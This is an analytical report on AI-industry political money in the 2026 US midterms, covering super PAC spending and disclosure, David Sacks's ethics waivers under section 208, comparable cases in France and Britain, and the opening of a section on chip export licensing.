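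By late October, American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The two recipient companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and list mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the payments covered advertising, media placement and consulting.

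Campaign groups must report the businesses they pay. If a super PAC pays one company and that company hires everyone else, the public cannot see which pollsters, consultants or advertising firms did the work. A lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center suggested that some of these firms may not want people to know whom they work for. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC has not settled whether they are and, as of late October, could not because it had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

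### Public First and the terms of Anthropic's gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The non-profit doesn't have to disclose its donors, and it passes money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First has mostly passed its money on to the other two. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

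Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Many people expected the first gift to pay for election advertisements. But in April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*) that the company had barred using the money to influence federal elections. Anthropic (2026) later said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

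The restriction has a limited effect because Anthropic's gift can free up other donors' money for elections. Suppose the non-profit plans to spend $20 million from other donors, half on education and half on elections. If Anthropic's gift pays for the education instead, the non-profit can spend all $20 million on elections without breaking Anthropic's terms. No published evidence shows that Public First Action did this, but outsiders can't rule it out.

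Some Anthropic staff have given to the super PACs in their own names. Dario Amodei gave $1 million and five colleagues gave about $2.2 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Amodei has a stake in Anthropic as a co-founder, and the others probably hold shares too, so the donors have a financial interest in AI policy as well as opinions about it.

Most of the money came from donors who are not publicly known. According to Koltai's figures, the non-profit passed about $24.3 million to the three super PACs, roughly four fifths of what they raised. If Anthropic's terms were followed, this money came from people or organisations that have not identified themselves. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called the secrecy ironic for a group that campaigns for openness at AI companies. The article noted that Leading the Future's super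 PACs were more open about their donors, though the network also runs its own non-profit.

Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC had spent a combined $26.4 million on campaigns by 1 December, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). That was about 70 percent of what Leading the Future had spent.

### Innovation Council Action's missing $100 million

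A third group, Innovation Council Action, pledged $100 million for the midterms, as much as Leading the Future, but spent almost nothing on elections. It launched in March 2026 under Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that the group set up a super PAC and then dissolved it without raising or spending any money, and found no record of gifts to other super PACs.

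The group has not explained what happened to the $100 million. Likely donors may have already committed their money to Leading the Future, or the group may have pledged money that it hoped to raise but no donor backed. Announcing a sum can also work as a threat even if nobody spends the money, but only until politicians find out.

A company filing in Utah lists three directors. Two are Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the venture firm founded by the White House adviser David Sacks. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Craft Ventures said it was neither a donor to the group nor involved in it, and that its employees may serve on non-profit boards in a personal capacity.

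The filing shows that close business associates of Sacks help govern the group, which he endorsed at its launch. It doesn't show that Sacks directs the group or that Craft Ventures paid for it. Because the group can keep its donors secret, outsiders cannot check Craft's denial.

Innovation Council Action has since turned to other kinds of influence. Its director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist in the autumn, and it sponsored a policy event with the conservative news site Breitbart. It also posts videos of Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other sceptics of AI regulation. The Midas Project, an AI advocacy group, has compiled evidence suggesting that a paid influencer campaign amplified some of these videos, but the evidence does not show who paid for it.

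### The donors' reasons and a former partner's objection

The donors say they are defending a national interest. Moffatt and Vlasto wrote that leadership in AI would define economic growth, national security and America's place in the world, and that "demagoguery" should not distract lawmakers, according to NOTUS. They promised to help candidates who "grasp the stakes". The industry also argues that differing state rules could slow development. Anthropic explained its first gift by writing that AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology, that no federal framework was in sight, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

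In June 2026, John O'Farrell, the first general partner that Andreessen Horowitz hired, published *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* in the *New York Times*. O'Farrell (2026) argued that Leading the Future raised its money to intimidate politicians who engage with AI regulation, not to argue for a policy. His main evidence was its campaign against Bores. The advertisements barely mentioned AI and instead said Bores had made money developing technology for the immigration enforcement agency, a claim Bores called false. O'Farrell thought every other legislator would see the campaign as a warning.

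O'Farrell accepts that bad regulation could cripple a useful technology and that politicians have proposed some poorly informed rules. He would rather the industry pay for university courses on AI for politicians and the public, trials of AI in public services, and research on sharing its economic gains. He also opposed Public First's spending, because he thinks huge political spending distorts elections whichever side does it.

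Public First argues that politicians who support regulation need protection. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone" when they back AI safeguards. If only opponents of regulation have a large fund, a legislator who drafts an AI bill faces the political risk alone, and a rival fund reduces that risk. But politicians on both sides may then depend on wealthy donors, as O'Farrell fears.

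He is inferring the motive, but people outside the firm read the strategy similarly. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns those who push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First offers them support. O'Farrell predicted that the spending would fail because voters distrust both AI and the influence of the wealthy.

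### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan. The Democratic primary on 23 June was the decisive contest. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him, and the two networks together spent $21.3 million, according to Sledge. That was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries.

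Rogelberg's total of $27 million covers more groups, with $19 million from all the super PACs that backed Bores for his views on AI safety and $8 million from Leading the Future. By either count, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had been the favourite and benefited from $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed. Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores and said he would not take his cues from either company. The campaign against Bores may also have helped him. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, wrote that he gained support after Leading the Future attacked him.

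As a new member, Bores would have had little effect on federal law. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. As a message, the result was ambiguous. A politician could conclude that writing an AI law attracts $8 million of hostile advertising, or that it attracts even more spending in support and that the winner will back regulation anyway.

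### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the super PACs that favour light regulation struggled (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Published totals for AI money in the election differ widely because they count different things. The largest total for AI alone is the Campaign Legal Center's count of more than $180 million given by AI companies and leading individuals, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), gives a total for what AI super PACs themselves spent.

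| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts by AI firms and leading individuals to super PACs and non-profits, by September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
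| $37.6 million | Campaign spending by Leading the Future's network | Citation Needed |

Leading the Future spent heavily on only one contested seat in the general election. Its arms spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, according to Stan. Citation Needed's later total is $5.2 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

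The other contested races involved less AI money. The next table uses figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, published the day after the vote. The table includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks.

| Race | AI group and spending | Outcome for that group |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican in her primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
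| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for the Republican | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Lost |
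| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for the Republican | Lost |

By White's count that morning, crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, and six of those nine losses involved AI money. Among these races, Leading the Future had spent on the general election only in the South Carolina race. The dollar total is an even weaker measure of how AI spending fared, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing sides was crypto money that failed to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

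These defeats don't prove that AI money put voters off. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well, and the Colorado success was the defeat of a Republican. There are some signs of a backlash, though. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them. However, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, paid for the poll, and most voters see advertisements that never mention AI.

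### Why a high win rate proves little

A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted nearly all of the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

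A fund can reach such a win rate without changing any result. Suppose favourites win 97 percent of the time and each side has an even chance in competitive races. A fund that backed 74 favourites and took a side in 18 competitive races could expect to win about 81 of 92, or 88 percent, even if its spending had no effect. Fairshake won 84, and the three extra wins could easily be luck. Its 2024 record is also weak evidence that its spending changed results, because in a sample of 39 candidates endorsed by a crypto advocacy group, 32 were incumbents.

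Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, also mostly in safe seats. Sledge reported that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Sledge's sources thought the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. Some of the caution may have been strategic. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so money spent on the primary can matter more than money spent in November. Crypto groups also did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive races backed winners.

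Spending on a safe candidate may still earn goodwill. Think Big spent about $1 million each on Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, two New York Democrats who will vote on AI laws whether or not they needed the help. Their victories don't indicate whether the spending will influence those votes. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write, so any deterrent effect is equally hard to measure.

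OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The $100 million that Leading the Future announced in 2025 would have paid for twelve campaigns like the one against Bores. The group finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more such campaigns.

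## Investors in government posts and former officials with stakes

A few investors have joined the government. David Sacks, co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, led White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while still a partner at his firm. American law normally makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but Sacks was allowed to because the White House had waived the law for him in writing.

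### What the conflict-of-interest law forbids

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the federal criminal code, applies to everyone who works for the executive branch, including part-time advisers. An official breaks it when all of these are true:

- The official takes a personal and substantial part in a government decision. Giving advice counts, even if somebody else decides.
- The decision concerns a "particular matter", such as a contract, an investigation or a rule for one industry. Government regulations exclude broad policies that affect a large and varied group, such as a general tax cut.
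- The decision would directly and predictably affect a financial interest.
- The official knows about that interest.

The law counts the official's own financial interests and those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner with general liability, and any organisation that the official serves as a director or employee. This greatly affects an official who keeps a job at a venture firm. Suppose a rule would raise a startup's value by $50 million and a fund owns 10 percent of the startup. The fund would gain $5 million. An official who receives a tenth of the fund's 20 percent carried interest would personally gain about $100,000, but the law would attribute the whole $5 million to that official.

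The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interests Considerations* (2024), a guide for agency ethics officials, explains how the conflict-of-interest rule applies to private funds. An official with money in a fund has an interest in every company the fund owns. Carried interest counts the same way as an investor's share. The guide also warns that a fund that can still demand more money from its investors will probably buy new companies, and each purchase may create a new conflict.

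An official with a conflict can stay out of the decision, sell the holding or get a waiver. Regulations exempt small holdings of listed shares, generally up to $15,000 where a decision concerns one company. An official with $10,000 of Nvidia shares can work on an Nvidia contract, for example. The same amount in a private startup gets no exemption, so the rule is stricter for venture investors than for people who own listed shares.

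### Part-time officials and the two waiver tests

The U.S. Code defines a special government employee as someone who serves for at most 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. The category lets the government appoint outside experts who would not give up their careers for a temporary job. Most officials may not accept private pay for their government work, but special government employees may. A venture partner in such a post can therefore keep a partnership, its income and its shares. Section 208 still applies, so the partner needs a waiver to work on matters that would affect those shares.

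The test for a waiver depends on the job.

| Position | What the appointing official must conclude |
|---|---|
| Ordinary official, or special government employee outside an advisory committee | The interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work |
| Special government employee on a federal advisory committee | The government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict |
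| President or vice president | Nothing, because section 208 does not apply to them |

Suppose an adviser has $40 million in AI startups, a third of their wealth. To let the adviser run AI policy, the White House would have to conclude that the stake is unlikely to affect their judgement, which would be hard to defend. If the same adviser joined an advisory committee, the White House could accept that the conflict was serious and decide that the adviser's knowledge outweighed it.

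In both cases the person who appointed the official grants the waiver, and that person already wanted the official in the job. The government must give the public a copy on request, but the law does not require it to publish the waiver otherwise.

### What Sacks sold and kept

Sacks wanted a part-time post from the start. Fortune's *Trump AI and crypto ‘czar’ role is being scaled back* (2024) reported that Craft managed more than $3 billion and that he was a director or board observer at nearly a dozen startups. He said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley.

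Sacks received separate waivers for crypto and AI. The crypto waiver is dated 5 March 2025, but the date of the AI waiver is less clear. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, said the White House issued it in June, while *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) dated both waivers to March. Axios (2025) reported that the AI waiver appeared online in June, so the most likely explanation is that the White House signed it in the spring and published it later. The date matters because Sacks was already working on AI policy that spring. His lawyers deny that he ever lacked the necessary ethics letter.

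| Holding | What Sacks did with it |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin and other crypto holdings | He and Craft sold more than $200 million, at least $85 million of it his own |
| Amazon, Meta and xAI | Sold, or started to sell |
| About 90 venture funds, including Sequoia's | Started to sell |
| BitGo, which stores crypto for other companies | Kept, at about 2.5 percent of his assets |
| Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software | Kept, at about 1.1 percent of his assets |
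| 449 companies with ties to AI | Kept, directly or through Craft |
| His partnership in Craft | Kept |

The crypto figures come from Weiss (2025), *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, and the count of AI companies comes from the Times.

In the crypto waiver, the White House accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. It reasoned that his remaining private shares in digital-asset companies were too small to affect his work because they made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. Loizos appears to be mistaken in describing the 3.8 percent as Sacks's stake in Craft's entire portfolio. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who quoted the waiver in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), applied the figure only to the digital-asset companies, and BitGo and Lightning Labs alone account for 3.6 of the 3.8 points.

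The White House used a different argument for AI. It wrote that many of the software companies in Sacks's portfolio did not use AI in their core business "in any material way", although many probably would in future. This was a weak reason to disregard them, because Sacks's job was to speed up the adoption of AI, which would help turn his stakes in these companies into conflicts of interest.

Both waivers had limits. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, the crypto waiver covered matters "of general applicability", meaning rules for the whole industry. Sacks could work on a law for every company that handles digital dollars, but the waiver would not have let him decide a contract or investigation involving BitGo.

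### Why "over 99 percent" reveals little

The White House said that Sacks had started or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. That percentage depends on which holdings the White House counted, and it does not show how much money Sacks still had at stake.

Sacks's public filings do not give the value of what he kept, so the amounts in this example are invented. An official owns $300 million in listed technology shares and crypto, $2 million in startups that the government labels as AI companies, and $150 million in startups that it labels as software companies. The official then sells the shares and crypto. If only the first two groups count as possible conflicts, the official has sold 99.3 percent of those holdings ($300 million of $302 million). If the software companies count too, the figure falls to 66 percent. In both cases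 the official still owns $152 million of startups, and a policy that raised their value by a tenth would earn the official $15.2 million.

The 3.8 percent figure has the same problem. Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University who specialises in government ethics, told Loizos that 3.8 percent of a law professor's assets is very different from 3.8 percent of Sacks's. If his assets were $1 billion, that share would be $38 million. Clark also argued that the White House had to consider the potential profit and had not done so. Potential profit matters for startups because a few of them may multiply in value.

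BitGo is the best example of the danger. Craft owned 7.8 percent of the company, a stake the Times valued at more than $130 million based on BitGo's 2023 valuation. In 2025 Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a constant price of $1. BitGo, which works with companies that issue stablecoins, celebrated the law and filed to go public two months after it passed. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo, which is probably true of the text, but a law can be very valuable to a company without mentioning it.

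Selling everything would have been difficult. Listed shares can be sold in seconds, but selling shares in a private startup often requires the company's consent and a buyer who will accept little information. Stakes in venture funds are harder still to sell. If an investor has promised a fund $10 million and paid in $6 million, a buyer has to pay for companies that nobody has priced recently and take on the duty to supply the other $4 million. The fund's managers can usually refuse the transfer, and the seller often has to accept a discount.

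A partner's carried interest is the hardest holding to sell, because its value depends on the partner's own work and on exits that may be years away. Even after a sale, the partner keeps a financial interest if the price depends on later results. Warren asked the ethics office whether the price of Sacks's Sequoia funds was now fixed, because a fixed price would mean that later policies could not change what he received.

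Full-time officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone capital gains tax by moving the money into broad funds or government bonds, but Congress excluded special government employees from this relief. Sacks's claim that public service cost him a lot of money is therefore plausible, especially since he gave up a stake in xAI before it became part of SpaceX.

### The 449 AI investments

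In November 2025, the Times reported that Sacks had 708 technology investments, of which at least 449 had ties to AI. Sacks's waiver labelled 11 of these companies as AI interests. The Times found that it labelled the other 438 as software or hardware makers, even though they advertised AI products and 41 of them had "AI" in their names. People sometimes add the 438 to the 449 by mistake. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work*, for example, lists the 438 companies "plus" the 449.

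The Times was right that the waiver's labels hid many companies with an interest in AI policy. But almost every software company was advertising some AI feature by 2025, so the Times's count includes companies that a change in AI policy would hardly affect. The count also doesn't measure how much money is involved. Most of a venture portfolio's value usually sits in a few companies, so one of these stakes could matter more than 400 others.

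The paper's other evidence concerned particular companies and events:

- The AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to write, encouraged American production of military drones. He had stakes in Anduril and other defence startups, and Anduril won a $159 million Army contract two months after the plan came out.
- Vultron, which sells AI software to government contractors, announced $22 million in new funding in July 2025 and named the White House AI adviser as co-founder of one of its investors.
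- Sacks stayed on the board of Glue, an AI chat startup that he had helped to found and that announced $20 million in funding in October.
- He asked his podcast, *All-In*, to host the event at which Trump launched the AI Action Plan. The organisers offered sponsors a private reception and other access for $1 million each, until Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host.

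The companies and Sacks's spokeswoman, Hoffman, responded to some of these points. Anduril said it had worked with the Army before the plan existed. Vultron's chief executive and Hoffman said Craft had committed the money for Vultron and Glue before Sacks took office. Hoffman also said the reception never took place and *All-In* lost money on the event. These answers make it unlikely that Sacks arranged the contract or the funding.

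They do not address the benefit Craft may get from having a partner in the White House. Vultron's chief executive said the company had named Sacks because he was "a big name in A.I." Before Trump took office, another venture investor told Fortune that the job would help Craft raise bigger funds and win competitive deals. Section 208 can do little about this, because it covers decisions that directly affect a known financial interest, and a reputation that grows with the job does not result from any one decision.

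### Sacks's reply and the critics' case

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said the reporters moved on to a new accusation each time he disproved one. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reported that he had hired defamation lawyers. They wrote that he had taken every step the ethics office required and that some claims about his influence on government purchasing were "completely made up". The Times said it remained confident in its reporting. The White House called his advice an invaluable asset and said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the relevant holding or received a waiver.

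Friends in the technology industry also defended him. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary". The argument behind such praise is that people who understand AI companies have usually worked for them or invested in them. A government that rejected everyone with a stake would have fewer experts to choose from and might rely more on lobbyists for technical advice.

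Clark objects that the waivers contained no rigorous analysis. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), she called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to an advance pardon. An official with a valid waiver does not break section 208, so nobody would be able to prosecute Sacks, she told Loizos. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, said the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgement.

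The two sides also disagree about the ethics office's role. Sacks said the office had approved his waivers. According to Warren's letter, the White House wrote in the crypto waiver that it had consulted the office but made the decision itself. Warren asked what the office had recommended. Trump had fired its director in February 2025, and by May his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was also its acting director. Sacks may well be right that the office raised no objection, but an office led by a member of the president's cabinet could not independently check the president's staff.

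The case against Sacks is stronger on his financial interests than on his motives. He favoured light regulation, wide sales of American chips and federal preemption, all of which suited his portfolio but also matched his public opinions and those of the president who appointed him. The known facts are consistent with an adviser who believed in his policies and would also have profited from them.

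### Counting 130 days

Sacks's right to keep his job at Craft depended on the 130-day limit. In September 2025, eight Democratic and independent members of Congress sent him a letter asking how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July.

Craft said that he split his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. That was possible but tight, because two and a half days a week for a full year comes to exactly 130 days. The ethics office counts any day on which an adviser does more than trivial work, wherever they do it. One day of calls from California each week would have added 52 days over the year. The White House counted only the days on which he worked as AI and crypto adviser, and nobody outside it could check the count because it published no list of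 those days.

Senator Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had already introduced a bill that, according to Warren's office, would have required the ethics office to agree to such waivers, made Sacks's financial disclosure public, and kept him out of more decisions that affected his investments.

### The advisory council

Sacks left the AI and crypto post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who once worked for the investor Peter Thiel. The council writes reports and recommendations but, according to FinTech Weekly, does not negotiate the wording of laws with Senate staff, as Sacks had done on crypto.

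His formal power is therefore smaller, but the legal test for a waiver is also easier. The council is a federal advisory committee, so the White House may let a member work on a matter despite a serious conflict of interest if its need for that person's services outweighs the conflict. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) found that 12 of the 13 members were industry executives or venture investors with significant interests in AI. They include Marc Andreessen, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and David Friedberg, an investor who presents *All-In* with Sacks. Because so many members have similar interests, the council is unlikely to hear much internal disagreement about policies that help the industry. Two of Sacks's business associates, both Craft executives, are also directors of the advocacy group Innovation Council Action.

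Sriram Krishnan left his partnership at Andreessen Horowitz before he became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Once someone leaves a firm, section 208 no longer counts the firm's interests as their own. Ethics rules instead bar former fund employees for one year from matters in which their old firm is a party, unless their agency permits it. That rule would cover a contract with Andreessen Horowitz but not a policy on open-weight models, which would affect hundreds of companies.

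Partners who leave a venture firm may still have a financial interest in it. They often keep the carried interest they have already earned, which is a share of a fund's profits, and the ethics office treats it like any other stake in the fund. A former partner who keeps carried interest therefore has a conflict until they sell it or get a waiver.

### The president and his family

None of these rules applies to the president. Section 208 covers officers and employees of the executive branch, but the criminal code defines those terms to exclude the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges. A president can hardly stay out of a decision that only the president can make. Earlier presidents often chose to sell their holdings or put them in trusts or broad funds.

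Donald Trump's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., is a partner at 1789 Capital, a venture firm that has invested in xAI, Anduril and Reflection AI. Reflection and 1789 Capital both signed the 2026 open letter on open weights. Government decisions on open models, military contracts and federal preemption could change the value of these companies. Section 208 does not apply to the president, and it would not cover his son's holdings if it did, because it includes an official's spouse and minor children but not adult children.

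The Trump family also has a financial link with a foreign buyer of American AI chips. Its crypto company, World Liberty Financial, issues a stablecoin, and in 2025 an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi used $2 billion of it to buy a stake in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the dollars that back the coins, which at 4 percent would be $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use. Weeks later, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of AI chips, a deal that Sacks helped negotiate.

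The timing does not prove that the payment influenced the deal. The administration had its own reasons for selling chips to the Emirates, and the White House denies that the president has any conflict of interest, saying his children manage his assets. But there is no waiver, and no ethics official has to judge whether the interest is too large, so the public has less information about the president's conflicts than about Sacks's.

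### Cédric O and the EU AI Act

France's best-known case is that of Cédric O, the government's digital minister from 2019 to 2022. In 2023, he became an adviser to the new company Mistral and received founders' shares. French press reports said that his consulting company had paid €176 for a stake of roughly 1 percent, which was worth about €23 million by that December.

At the time, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. O said the law could kill Mistral, and in June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticised the Parliament's version. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

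France's ethics authority, the HATVP, examines the jobs ministers take after leaving office. In 2022 it let O set up his consulting business on condition that, for three years, he did not lobby his former government colleagues or the officials who had worked for him. It did not stop him from arguing in public or lobbying in Brussels. He also joined a committee that advised the French government on generative AI, as did Mistral's chief executive. French senators accused him of a conflict of interest, and he replied that he had followed the authority's conditions.

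It is hard to tell how much O contributed to France's position. The government wanted a French competitor to the American AI companies, and the state investment bank Bpifrance had bought shares in Mistral, so France would have had a reason to protect the company even without him. Germany also had an AI developer to protect and took the same position. The countries got only part of what they wanted. The final law requires every developer of general-purpose models to publish some information about training, but it applies the heavier safety duties only to the most powerful models and sets lighter documentation rules for most open ones.

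The campaign then turned to delaying the law. General Catalyst, one of Mistral's investors, helped launch the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies and investors. In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed the group's letter asking for a two-year pause on key parts of the Act. The European Commission refused at first, but proposed a delay four months later.

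In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. The companies got a 16-month delay on the main deadline, not the two years they had asked for.

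The delay was a success for the campaign, but other factors contributed heavily. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, several governments wanted a delay, and the US administration was pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. Mistral gained less than its customers because the delay did not remove the duties for general-purpose models, which had already taken effect in August 2025.

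### Hogarth and Clifford in Britain

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new taskforce on advanced models, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth was a partner at Plural, a venture firm he had co-founded in 2022, and had stakes in more than 50 AI companies. The government asked him to sell holdings. Unlike Sacks, Hogarth wanted governments to do more. In a *Financial Times* essay two months before his appointment, he had called for a slower race towards very powerful AI and disclosed that he was an investor.

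Hogarth's holdings included shares in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would test. He agreed to sell his personal shares in companies that built such models or tools to make them safe. He could otherwise have gained from a favourable report on Anthropic or a harsh one on a competitor. The sale removed the holdings closest to his daily work, but it did not cover every AI company he had backed, and those that build on large models could still have an interest in how Britain regulates them.

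Matt Clifford had more widely spread financial interests through Entrepreneur First, a firm he co-founded that helps people start companies and takes an early stake in them. Clifford helped organise Britain's 2023 AI summit and wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, which called for more public computing power and more government purchases from startups. He then advised the prime minister on carrying it out until he stepped down in July 2025 for family reasons.

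Clifford stayed at Entrepreneur First while doing this work. Britain relies mainly on part-time advisers declaring their interests and staying out of decisions about particular companies. That would keep Clifford away from a contract for a startup he had backed, but would do little to limit his role in a plan to help startups in general. The American waivers left a similar gap because they let Sacks work on rules for an entire industry.

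### Where the safeguards differed

| Person | Main safeguard | Who set it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Partial sale and two waivers | The White House, after consulting the ethics office | Policy for industries in which he still had stakes |
| Cédric O | Three-year limit on lobbying former colleagues | An independent authority | Public campaigning, lobbying in Brussels, owning shares |
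| Ian Hogarth | Sale of shares in companies close to his work | The government that appointed him | Other AI holdings |
| Matt Clifford | Declaring interests and staying out of company decisions | The government that appointed him | Policies that help startups in general |

Hogarth's arrangement was the most effective because it removed the incentive, so nobody had to judge whether it affected him. It was also easier than a full sale by Sacks would have been. Both men were partners in venture firms, but Hogarth personally owned the shares closest to his work and could sell them himself. Sacks had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, many of them through Craft. To remove his interest in those, the White House would have had to make him leave the firm and give up his future carried interest, and he had said from the beginning that he wanted to stay.

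France had the most independent oversight, but its rules covered O's contacts and not his financial interests. A waiver can also hurt public confidence more than having no rule if the people who sign it answer to the same president as the adviser. In the American system, the public saw the holdings of Sacks, a special government employee, only as percentages of an unknown total. The simplest improvement would be to publish the value of what an adviser keeps, at least in broad ranges, as full-time senior officials already do.

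## Chip exports and foreign investment

Export policy gives investors and companies with White House access an unusual opportunity, because officials can open or close a market worth billions of dollars without a vote in Congress. The US government changed its policy on AI chip exports six times between January 2025 and November 2026. Nvidia had the most at stake each time, as the largest seller of these chips and one of the largest investors in the companies that buy them.

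### Who decides what Nvidia may sell

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence for which countries, and how strictly officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" they may approve them. Switching from presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market.

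BIS sends licence applications to the Defense, State and Energy departments. If the departments disagree, the dispute moves up through committees of more senior officials and can reach the president. A similar interagency committee decides by majority vote whom to add to the Entity List.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from this requirement. BIS can also privately notify a single company that a product now needs a licence. Licence applications are confidential, but the senior members of the responsible congressional committees can demand them. Rep. Gregory Meeks's office cited this power when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for records of chip sales to China.

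This secrecy makes sense because a public debate would give foreign buyers time to stockpile chips. But it also means a company needs to persuade only a few people, and its opponents may not know what it has asked for. If the president agrees with the company, the departments' objections matter little.

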